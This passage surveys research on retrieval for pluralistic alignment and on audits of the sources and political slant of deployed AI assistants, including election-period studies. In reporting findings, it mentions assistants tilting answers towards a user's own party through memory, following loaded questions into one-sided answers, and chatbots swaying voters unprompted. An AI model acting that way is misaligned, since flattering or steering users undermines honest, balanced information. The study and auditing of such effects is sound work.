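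A more demanding test uses newer models and retrieves a person's own past answers. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, sampled 500 members of a Dutch household panel and predicted their 2023 answers from their earlier answers to other surveys. The table shows results for GPT-5.4. The distance in the last column is zero when the model's answers to a question have the same proportions as the panel's.

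| Information about the person | Exact answer predicted | Distance from the panel's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| Background | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Background and a written profile | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| The same, plus related past answers | 53.1% | 0.306 |

Retrieval raised accuracy by one point and accounted for about a seventh of the fall in distance. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar pattern. The proportions improved far more than the individual predictions, so the method is more useful for distributional pluralism than for predicting what a particular person thinks. Accuracy was similar across sexes, age groups and household types. It was worst in the cases where pluralism matters most, which were people with unusual patterns of answers and questions that divided the panel.

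### Norms and past judgements in the prompt

A builder can also retrieve a statement of what people in a country generally believe. Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, gave a model each country's most common answers to five survey questions on each topic. The model turned each answer into a norm, then wrote a broader norm for the topic. One norm for the United States was that most Americans believe in life after death. The prompt for each test question included the norms for its country and topic.

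Wang and colleagues tested three models that write out their reasoning before answering and compared their answers with the most common answer in each of 18 countries, scoring a perfect match as 100. The largest model scored 65.55 when told only to answer as someone from the country, 67.21 with survey examples and 68.24 with norms. If every question had four options, the norms would have reduced the typical error from 1.03 options to 0.95. The norms also raised the scores of the two smaller models by 0.4 and 1.7 points, while survey examples lowered both.

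Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning helps a model use norms, but their evidence is mixed. An ordinary model of the same size as their largest one gained only slightly less from the same norms (2.30 points against 2.69), and it started from a higher score and reached 68.86.

National norms describe beliefs, but an assistant also has to decide how to respond to a request. To guide that decision, *Spica* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) retrieved past cases, each containing a request to an assistant, five kinds of response and ratings of how appropriate each response was. The raters were American Democrats and Republicans, split into four groups by party and by whether they regularly took part in religious activities.

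An ordinary retriever would pick the cases most similar to the new request. Spica also looks for cases on which the group agrees and has strong preferences. It ranks them by

predicted mismatch = w₁ × distance + w₂ × stability + w₃ × contrast + c

Distance measures how much the old request differs from the new one. Stability is higher when members rate the same response alike, and contrast is higher when each member rates the various responses differently. If two members both rate a refusal 1 and a direct answer 5, the case has high stability and high contrast. If both rate every response 3, they agree but show no preference. The researchers fitted the weights so that the score predicts how much the group's ratings of an old case would differ from its ratings of a new one. The system retrieves the cases with the smallest predicted difference.

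New raters from each group then compared GPT-4o's answers with and without retrieved cases, rating them from 1 to 5. The table shows how much the ratings changed with retrieval.

| Group | Cases chosen by similarity | Cases chosen by Spica |
|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Non-religious Democrats | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Religious Republicans | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Non-religious Republicans | −0.11 | +0.05 |

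With retrieval by similarity alone, Democrats rated the answers higher than without retrieval and Republicans rated them slightly lower, even though each group's cases carried that group's own ratings. With Spica, all four groups preferred the answers with retrieval, but only by a tenth of a point or less. Averaged over the groups, no method was significantly better than another. Spica's improvement of 0.16 points over similarity was statistically significant for non-religious Republicans and just short of significance for religious ones. With a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, retrieval made almost no difference.

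The effect may be small partly because the design guaranteed only two ratings per group for each case, which is weak evidence of whether a group agrees. Models may also be poor at learning from such examples. *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* found that off-the-shelf models struggle to work out a user's preferences from past feedback in the prompt.

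### Facts about a culture

Retrieval should be more useful where the model lacks facts. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) compared retrieval from a curated collection with web search. The collection had about 468,000 entries from four sources, including Wikipedia summaries and descriptions of customs drawn from TikTok and Reddit. The researchers tested the collection with three models but could test web search only with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

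One set of questions covered everyday life in ten countries. On the questions about Ethiopia, Gemini scored 60.3% unaided, 62.9% with the best version of the curated collection and 74.2% with web search. When asked for the country's most popular sports team, the model chose Real Madrid unaided, but with web search it chose the correct answer, "coffee" (the Ethiopian Coffee club).

Search also helped Gemini judge whether behaviour in a short story was acceptable in a given country. The curated collection helped less consistently. It lacked many necessary facts, and its retriever often found a text about the right country but the wrong situation. It was also skewed towards the United States, which accounted for about a quarter of the entries on customs. As with claim diversity, the benefit of retrieval depends on how much has been written about a place.

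A third test asked for the nationality of a person described by a trait, such as being "a fighter". The right response was to express uncertainty. Gemini did this best without retrieval, and with web search it chose the stereotyped nationality considerably more often. The researchers suggest that web pages can make stereotypes look like facts. The curated collection did less harm even though it contained nearly 7,000 stereotypes, perhaps because each was labeled as a stereotype.

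In the last test, nine people from each of the ten countries rated how culturally informed Gemini's stories about their country were. Neither kind of retrieval made a detectable difference, though the study was large enough to detect a modest one. Some stories did become more specific, such as one about a meal in Mexico that named many dishes and games when the model had retrieved texts. But with search, Gemini sometimes summarised the subject instead of telling a story, which lowered its ratings.

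Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues distinguish knowing facts about a culture from fluency, the ability to write like someone who has lived in it. Retrieval helped the models answer multiple-choice questions about cultural facts but had little effect on their fluency. The models were small and all the prompts were in English, so a current model working in the local language might do better.

### Does a better survey score mean better representation?

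A model can score better on a survey by copying the answer to a nearly identical question. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the norms were based on questions about the same topics as the test questions. The American norms on religion cover God, Heaven, Hell and life after death, and the World Values Survey has only a dozen questions on religious values. A model given these norms could answer the remaining questions without learning anything about how Americans apply their faith.

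Wang and colleagues also tried a different set of questions, but only on models they had trained. A model trained on reasoning that used the norms averaged 60.5, compared with 59.8 for one trained on survey answers alone. Jia and colleagues reduced the risk of copying by predicting answers to the panel's regular surveys from one-off surveys on other subjects, so their small gain in accuracy is more believable than a larger one from closely matched questions. A builder could also remove every retrieved item that a person judges to be a rewording of the test question.

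National averages cause a more serious problem. On Gallup's immigration question, a model that always gave the most common answer would get full marks under Wang and colleagues' measure while misstating the views of 65% of respondents. The measure even penalises knowledge of minority views. When the researchers built the norms from a full ranking of each country's answers instead of just the most common one, the largest model's gain fell from 2.69 points to 0.39. They say the extra information may act as noise, but it does so only because the test counts one answer per country as correct.

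Predicting individuals' answers doesn't remove the problem. Suppose 30% of a group opposes a policy and nothing in people's backgrounds shows which members do. The table compares three ways of predicting each member's answer, assuming the retrieved people are a random sample of the group.

| Rule | Predicted opposition | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Copy one retrieved person | 30% | 58% |
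| Follow the majority of three retrieved people | 22% | 61% |
| Always give the group's most common answer | 0% | 70% |

The most accurate rule eliminates the minority view, while the only one that preserves the proportions is the least accurate. Seo and colleagues found three summaries slightly more accurate than one (0.620 against 0.608) and recommend three. A builder who wants distributional pluralism should compare the spread of answers before following that advice.

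A model can predict the right proportion of answers to each question and still misrepresent how those answers combine in individual people. Jia and colleagues sorted the panel into clusters of people who answered alike, then did the same with the model's predictions. The two sets of clusters had almost nothing in common. For example, a model could correctly predict the share of churchgoers and the share of people who want less immigration, but be wrong about how many people are in both groups.

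Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, found a similar loss when models imitated members of a culture. Telling a model which culture to represent brought its answers closer to those of real people, but the answers were still less varied and reflected some subgroups more than others. The study introduces Re³Culture, a dataset from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in standard questionnaires about their values, then stated which values should take priority in everyday situations and how an assistant should respond. The dataset covers more than 6,000 questions about such situations. Yao and colleagues used it to study what a model should aim for, not to test retrieval.

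Their results are evidence against using questionnaires alone. A person's general values only weakly predicted the priorities that person chose in a concrete situation, and priorities could reverse from one topic to another. For example, someone may rate both family duty and independence as very important. Neither those ratings nor a retrieved summary of that person's values would show whether they think a daughter should turn down a job abroad to care for her parents.

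The way the researchers chose the situations may exaggerate this gap. GPT-5.2 screened the candidate situations, which had to draw different responses from models playing members of different cultures. Participants then kept only those they considered important, realistic and distinctive for their own culture. Questionnaires might be a better guide to more ordinary requests. The participants came from four Asian societies, and Yao and colleagues do not claim that the sample matches national populations exactly.

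Surveys still represent a population better than forum posts do. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), which examines a trade-off between cultural alignment and diversity, acknowledges that survey values may be outdated, unrepresentative or dependent on context, and responds that these concerns apply to the whole field. That is a fair defence of one study, but it doesn't give someone building a system a reason to trust the scores.

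A model can also reach a group's usual answer for reasons that the group would reject. One of Wang and colleagues' examples is whether Americans would mind having drug addicts as neighbours. The original model emphasised compassion and chose the less common answer. A version trained with norms chose the common one, citing community safety while still supporting treatment. Both responses included the same two values but ranked them differently. The test scores only the final choice, so a model that justified the common answer with contempt for addicts would have scored just as well.

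Yao and colleagues argue that researchers should ask people directly which value comes first. Ratings of finished answers, like those used for Spica, reflect fluency and helpfulness as well as agreement on values. Seo et al. (2026) object that existing methods treat values as separate, unstructured signals, so their later system, OG-MAR, also retrieves relations between values. These relations still have to fit the situation, because priorities change with the topic.

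In Re³Culture, people's priorities were more similar across situations when the people came from the same community and the situations concerned the same topic. It is therefore probably better to retrieve a group's judgements on similar past cases than its answers to general questionnaires. Each case would need to include the reasons for the judgements, and judgements from enough people to show where the group disagrees.

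## Checking the sources and answers of deployed assistants

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the documents, the prompt and the model. In a deployed assistant such as ChatGPT, the company controls all of these and can change any of them at any time. Outsiders can still audit the assistant by sending it questions and recording the results. An audit of viewpoints needs to cover three things: what the assistant searches for and reads, which pages it cites, and what its answer says.

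Suppose an answer on immigration leaves out the case for keeping it at its present level. If no search returned a page making that case, the cause is the search terms, the search engine or a lack of such pages on the web. If the assistant read such a page but cited only others, it dropped the view when selecting sources. If it cited the page for a statistic but ignored the argument, it dropped the view when writing the answer. Most audits cover only one or two of these possible causes, partly because assistants usually show their citations but not everything they read.

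### Fewer sources, but different ones

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared the pages that six AI services (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Google's AI Mode and Microsoft's Copilot Search) cite with the first page of results from Google and Bing. The 55,936 queries included keywords trending in the United States in July and August 2025, related questions that Google suggested, and 2,281 controversial questions from Quora. The researchers browsed in private mode and switched off ChatGPT's memory, so the results show what a user with no history would get.

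On average, an AI answer cited 4.3 pages from 3.4 websites, while a page of search results listed 10.3 pages from 7.3 websites. Grok cited nothing in 82% of its answers, and Gemini cited nothing in 38%. Even so, 37% of all the websites in the study appeared only in the AI answers. Another 38% appeared in both AI answers and search results, and about a quarter appeared only in Google or Bing results.

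The 37% figure is weaker evidence of variety than it sounds, because it pools all the queries and counts each website once, however often the services cited it. The six AI services also had more chances than the two search engines to turn up an unusual website, and a website on Google's second page counts as absent. The comparison for single queries is more useful. On average, an AI service and a search engine shared less than 40% of their websites for the same query. Someone who switches from Google to an assistant therefore gets different sources and fewer of them.

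Different sources don't necessarily bring different views. Zhang and colleagues measured political slant with scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets from −10 (left) to +10 (right). All eight services, including Google and Bing, leaned left on average. About 6.4% of the websites Gemini cited scored below −5. Grok did worst on neutrality, with only 16% of its answers having an average score of exactly zero. The researchers note that this contradicts public claims about its balance.

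An average of exactly zero is a poor test of balance. An answer passes if it cites one centrist outlet, or a far-left and a far-right outlet, but fails if its only source is slightly off centre. The scores are also approximate, because about half of the ratings were only categories, which the researchers replaced with each category's average. 44% of the queries were about entertainment or sport, so the averages are weak evidence about answers to contested questions.

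Rating each page separately has a similar limitation. In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored 3,996 pages returned by 12 systems on eight criteria, including accuracy, freshness and neutrality. Pages cited by GPT-5 averaged 4.55 out of 5 on neutrality, and those cited by Perplexity's Sonar Pro had the lowest average, 3.62. One of the researchers works for GenseeAI, whose search tool came third overall. A page scores well on neutrality if its tone is calm and it doesn't push one agenda. Pages can meet that standard and still all omit the same view. Partisan pages could score badly even if together they covered every view in its supporters' own words, so an auditor interested in pluralism has to assess the pages as a set.

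### Sources that AI wrote

A page can also contain an opinion that no person holds, if AI wrote it. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) submitted 712 real users' questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their websites. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers extracted the text of 19,154 of them. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 3,056 of these, or about 16%. Copilot had the highest share of flagged pages at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%.

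The true share of AI-written pages among the citations is probably higher. In tests, Pangram flagged none of 200 texts written by people before 2022, so false alarms seem rare. But it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishers of AI-written news. If it missed the same percentage of AI-written pages among the citations, the true share would be about 23%. This estimate is rough because the 105 articles all came from low-quality news sites and the researchers could not confirm that AI wrote every one.

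Blocking a few bad websites would not solve this. The 25 most-cited websites accounted for only 2.9% of the flagged pages, and two thirds of the websites with any flagged page had just one. An AI-written page may well be accurate, and some flagged pages were on US government websites. For a contested question, the bigger concerns are that such pages tend to repeat the claims models already make, and that readers can't find out whose view they represent. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 pages that Pangram had rated likely or highly likely to be AI-written and found no disclosure of AI use on any of them.

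Politics had the lowest share of flagged pages, at least 11% of cited sources, compared with 13% for the environment and 16% for health. The researchers counted unreadable pages as unflagged, so these figures are also underestimates.

### What five models read before the midterms

In *Inside AI’s election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) audited the first two layers in live assistants before the US midterm elections on November 3, 2026. They asked five models the same open question about each of the 35 Senate races on each of the 18 days up to and including the election. They saved more than 15,750 answers, about five for each model, race and day. For each answer, they traced the search terms the model wrote, the pages it found and the pages it cited.

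The models differed at the first step, choosing what to search for. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and concentrated on the candidates' positions. Grok searched for the candidates, the main issues and how to vote. These choices limit which views can reach the later steps.

The models also cited different sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly those of state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' campaign sites. More than half of Claude's were to news reports and most of the rest were to Wikipedia and polls, with almost none to campaign or government sites. The news outlet cited most often was the Associated Press for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the New York Times for Grok.

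Campaign sites are useful to someone who wants to know what the candidates believe, because they give each candidate's case in the candidate's own terms. They are also advertising, so an answer that cites one candidate's site but not the other's could be worse than one that cites neither. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any website that averages polls. Kalshi's prices reflect who bettors expect to win, not what voters want.

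Most pairs of models had less than 10% of their sources in common when asked the same question on the same day. This suggests that different assistants don't all rely on the same few top-ranked pages, at least for these races. But different pages can have the same content. Yahoo republishes other outlets' reporting, so two models could cite the same article at different URLs. The overlap between models should also be compared with the overlap between two answers from the same model. If two of Claude's answers to the same question had only 15% of their sources in common, most of the difference between models would be due to chance.

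States United's *AI and Elections* tested a more basic function, giving voters practical information, in late 2025 and early 2026. AI platforms became more accurate about voting procedures between the two rounds but still did not consistently direct voters to their state's official election website.

### Partisan sites that look like local news

A citation doesn't help readers judge where a claim comes from if the source hides who runs it. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested seven chatbots with election prompts involving 12 partisan websites that resemble local newspapers, six on the left and six on the right. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named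 in the text itself.

Two of these sites covered Alaska's Senate race. American Independent Media runs The Alaska Independent, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation is behind The Alaska Navigator. Readers can't tell this from either site's name. The Juneau Independent, a local news outlet with no connection to The Alaska Independent despite the similar name, identified the owners.

The reported percentages fit 24 answers per chatbot. ChatGPT cited a partisan site in 17 of them, Copilot and Perplexity in 13 each, Claude in 12, Gemini in 10, Meta AI in 9 and Grok in 7. With so few answers, each rate has a margin of error of almost 20 percentage points. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but the order of the chatbots in between could easily change in a second test. The prompts involved these sites, so chatbots probably cite partisan sites less often when answering ordinary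 election questions.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. These add up to 48.2%, so it seems no answer cited sites from both sides. NewsGuard attributes the imbalance to the progressive networks publishing much more often during the period. This resembles the experiment by Yang and colleagues in which extra documents for one side tilted the answers, except that here the extra documents came from real political groups.

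NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Its analysts wrote up the audit for Politico, and there are no reports of an independent group repeating it. Someone else could easily check the counts, but the result depends more on the choice of sites and prompts than on the counting.

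A partisan source can be useful for a contested question, as long as the answer attributes the argument to the group behind it. The simplest way to do this is to add the name of the source's owner to the citation, which requires someone to keep a list of owners.

### The same question from different users

All of these audits used fresh accounts or other settings with no personal history, but ChatGPT can draw on a regular user's earlier conversations. To measure the effect of this memory, researchers at Princeton recruited 160 US users of ChatGPT in five states with competitive Senate races. The preliminary results appear in the Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026).

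Between October 31 and November 3, a browser extension sent questions through each participant's own account. Some questions were about the candidates' positions or the effects of tariffs, and others were requests for advice, such as who to vote for if the cost of living matters most. The extension sent each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with the memory setting hidden.

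Asking twice with memory off is the clever part of the design. ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so some difference between the two settings would appear even if memory did nothing. The researchers therefore compared

effect of memory = (difference in slant between an answer with memory and one without) − (difference in slant between two answers without)

The result was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The answers also moved towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, roughly equivalent to one answer in twelve moving by a full point. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

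An effect of this size will rarely remove a side from an answer. It is in the same direction as the small tilt that Tang, Deas and colleagues found when they varied the political wording of search queries. The two effects could add up, since a user's history and wording tend to reflect the same political leaning, but the Princeton study could not test this because the wording of its questions was fixed.

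The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. The researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone between the two settings. This is the best evidence that auditing citations is not enough, because two users can get differently slanted summaries of the same sources.

The study used language models as judges, and the average shift of a tenth of a point is small compared with the disagreement expected between human raters. People who agree to install a research extension may not be typical users. With memory off, the model can often still see the user's full name and approximate location, so the comparison misses any effect these details have in both settings.

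### One-sided answers to debate questions

The most detailed audit of the answers themselves is an older one, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine public systems on 303 questions, with results as of August 27, 2025. Some systems were ordinary AI search engines, and others were "deep research" modes, which run many searches and write a long report. The researchers based 168 of the questions on ProCon debates and phrased each one to lean to one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

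A language model split each answer into statements and labelled each statement as for, against or neutral towards the position implied by the question. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against. A one-sided answer counted as overconfident if it received the top confidence score of 5. The table gives the results for the deep-research modes and GPT-5's ordinary web search.

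| System | Statements per answer | One-sided | Overconfident | Statements no source supports | Accurate citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 142 | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 53 | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 30 | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 web search | 35 | 69.7% | 16.4% | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 24 | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
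| Copilot Think Deeper | 37 | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 62.1% |

The test for one-sidedness is lenient in that a report with 141 statements against renewable energy and one in favour would pass. GPT-5's reports averaged 142 statements, yet more than half failed.

In another way, the test is harsh, because someone who asks why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels has requested one side of the argument. The rates therefore measure how often a system adds the other side unprompted when the question is loaded, not how often it would omit a side if asked neutrally whether renewable energy can replace fossil fuels. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5 Deep Research received opposite versions of the same question and gave a one-sided answer to each, so readers of the two reports would get opposite impressions of the debate.

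An answer with only neutral statements also counts as one-sided under the formula. This may partly explain why Copilot had the highest one-sidedness but no overconfidence. Only 13% of its statements were relevant to the question, so many answers may have contained few arguments on either side. An auditor could avoid this problem by reporting four categories (for, against, both and neither) as well as the balance between the two sides.

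The last two columns concern the link between the answer and its sources. To calculate them, the researchers made two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid marked which sources the statement cited, and the other marked which sources actually supported it. Then

citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement / all citations

citation thoroughness = citations whose source supports the statement / all pairs in which a source supports a statement

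In the paper's illustration, four of an answer's seven citations point to a supporting source, so its accuracy is 4/7, or 0.57. The support grid marks ten cases where a source supports a statement, and the answer cites four of them, so its thoroughness is 4/10.

Citation accuracy ranged from 31% to 79%, so readers who followed the citations would often have found a page that did not support the statement. On a contested question, an answer can therefore attribute an opinion to a group or outlet that never expressed it. The support labels came from a language model whose verdicts correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62), and the researchers could not read about 15% of the sources. These rates are good enough for comparing systems that differ widely, but a difference of a few points means little.

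More than a year has passed since these tests, and the companies have replaced most of the models, so current rates could be much better or worse. The tests are easy to repeat because they need only the public websites. The results would be more informative if testers asked each question in three wordings, one leaning each way and one neutral.

### What people do with the answers

An audit shows what people could have read, which may differ from what they take in. In early experiments, *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) compared ordinary web search with conversational search based on a language model. People asked more one-sided questions with the conversational system, especially when the model's answers reinforced their existing opinions.

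Together with the results on leading questions, this suggests a loop in which conversation encourages people to phrase their questions in line with their beliefs, the assistant follows the wording, and its one-sided answer prompts another such question. No experiment has followed the whole loop with current assistants. To do so, researchers would have to log what users ask over several turns and measure the range of views in each reply.

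The Center for Information Technology Policy cites two experiments suggesting that conversations with chatbots can also sway voters. In one, *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter and colleagues had 935 registered US voters discuss the presidential candidates with a model. The Democratic candidate's lead among them grew from 0.7% to 4.6%, although nobody had instructed the models to persuade anyone. Neither experiment compared conversations with and without retrieved documents, so they can't show whether retrieval makes an assistant more or less persuasive.

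Citations might make a one-sided answer more influential. Jin and colleagues refer to research in which citations raised users' trust even when users did not check them carefully. People in *Search Arena* also preferred answers with more sources. That trust is partly misplaced when a quarter or more of an assistant's citations don't support the text.

The missing experiment is fairly simple. Researchers could give people answers to the same question, each written from a different mix of documents, then ask them which views exist, why people hold them and how common each one is. This would measure what Agrawal and colleagues call fidelity. Existing audits instead have a language model rate the text.

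### What the companies aim for

An auditor also needs to know what a company has promised. OpenAI's 2025 evaluation of political bias penalises answers that omit perspectives, express a political opinion as the model's own, or refuse a political request without good reason. Anthropic described similar aims the same year in *Measuring political bias in Claude*. It wants the model to avoid offering unsolicited political opinions and to be able to make the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks. Its test sends the model matching requests from opposite sides, such as requests for essays for and against the same policy, and compares how thoroughly the model handles each.

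Covering the legitimate perspectives is called Overton pluralism, and making the best case for a viewpoint on request is called steerable pluralism. Neither company promised that its model's views would match those of a particular population, which is sensible for a product with users in many countries.

These tests cover the text of the answers but not the choice of sources. OpenAI left web search out of its evaluation because separate systems handle retrieval and source selection. But current information about an election has to come through those systems, and the midterm audits found most of the problems in them. A company could meet its own standard for even-handed writing and still send voters to a partisan site without naming the site's owner. The outside audits therefore test source selection, which the companies had not publicly measured in these evaluations.

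### What an auditor should record

The audits in this section are hard to compare. ChatGPT cited an average of about 3.7 pages per query in the study by Zhang and colleagues, calculated from that study's totals, and 14.7 in the study by Allaham and Diakopoulos. ChatGPT may have changed between the studies, but the queries also differed. The first study used mostly trending topics, and the second used questions on politics, health and the environment. Without a shared set of questions, it is impossible to tell how much each difference contributed to the gap.

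The table lists the details that would let another group repeat an audit or explain why its results differ.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Date and time of each answer | Products change without notice, and new pages appear daily during a campaign |
| Model version, and whether through the website, app or programming interface | Companies add instructions and search tools to their consumer products |
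| Search setting, and whether a search took place | Grok cited nothing in 82% of answers in one study |
| Account history, memory setting and location | Memory changed the slant of answers to identical questions |
| Exact wording, including an opposite version | Leading questions often produced one-sided answers |
| Search terms, pages read, pages cited and full answer | These show where a view disappeared |
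| Every repeated answer, not only the average | One answer may include a view that the next one omits |

Researchers can send thousands of questions through a programming interface at little cost, but people using the website never see those answers. States United adds that platforms change the format of their answers partly under commercial pressure, so an auditor should also save screenshots. A good compromise is to run the large test through the interface and repeat a sample of the questions on the website.

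An auditor who asks a question once can easily miss a view that appears in only some of the assistant's answers. But answers to the same question tend to resemble one another, so repeating a question adds less information than asking a new one. An auditor with a limited budget should ask many questions a few times each.

A study of the 2024 US presidential election shows that large, regular tests are possible. According to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*, researchers ran more than 12,000 prompts on 12 models almost daily from July to November and collected over 16 million answers. The dataset from *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, 2025) is public, so other researchers can score the old answers with new measures. To allow the same reanalysis of the pages an assistant retrieves, auditors should save each page's text along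 with its address, because publishers edit and delete pages.
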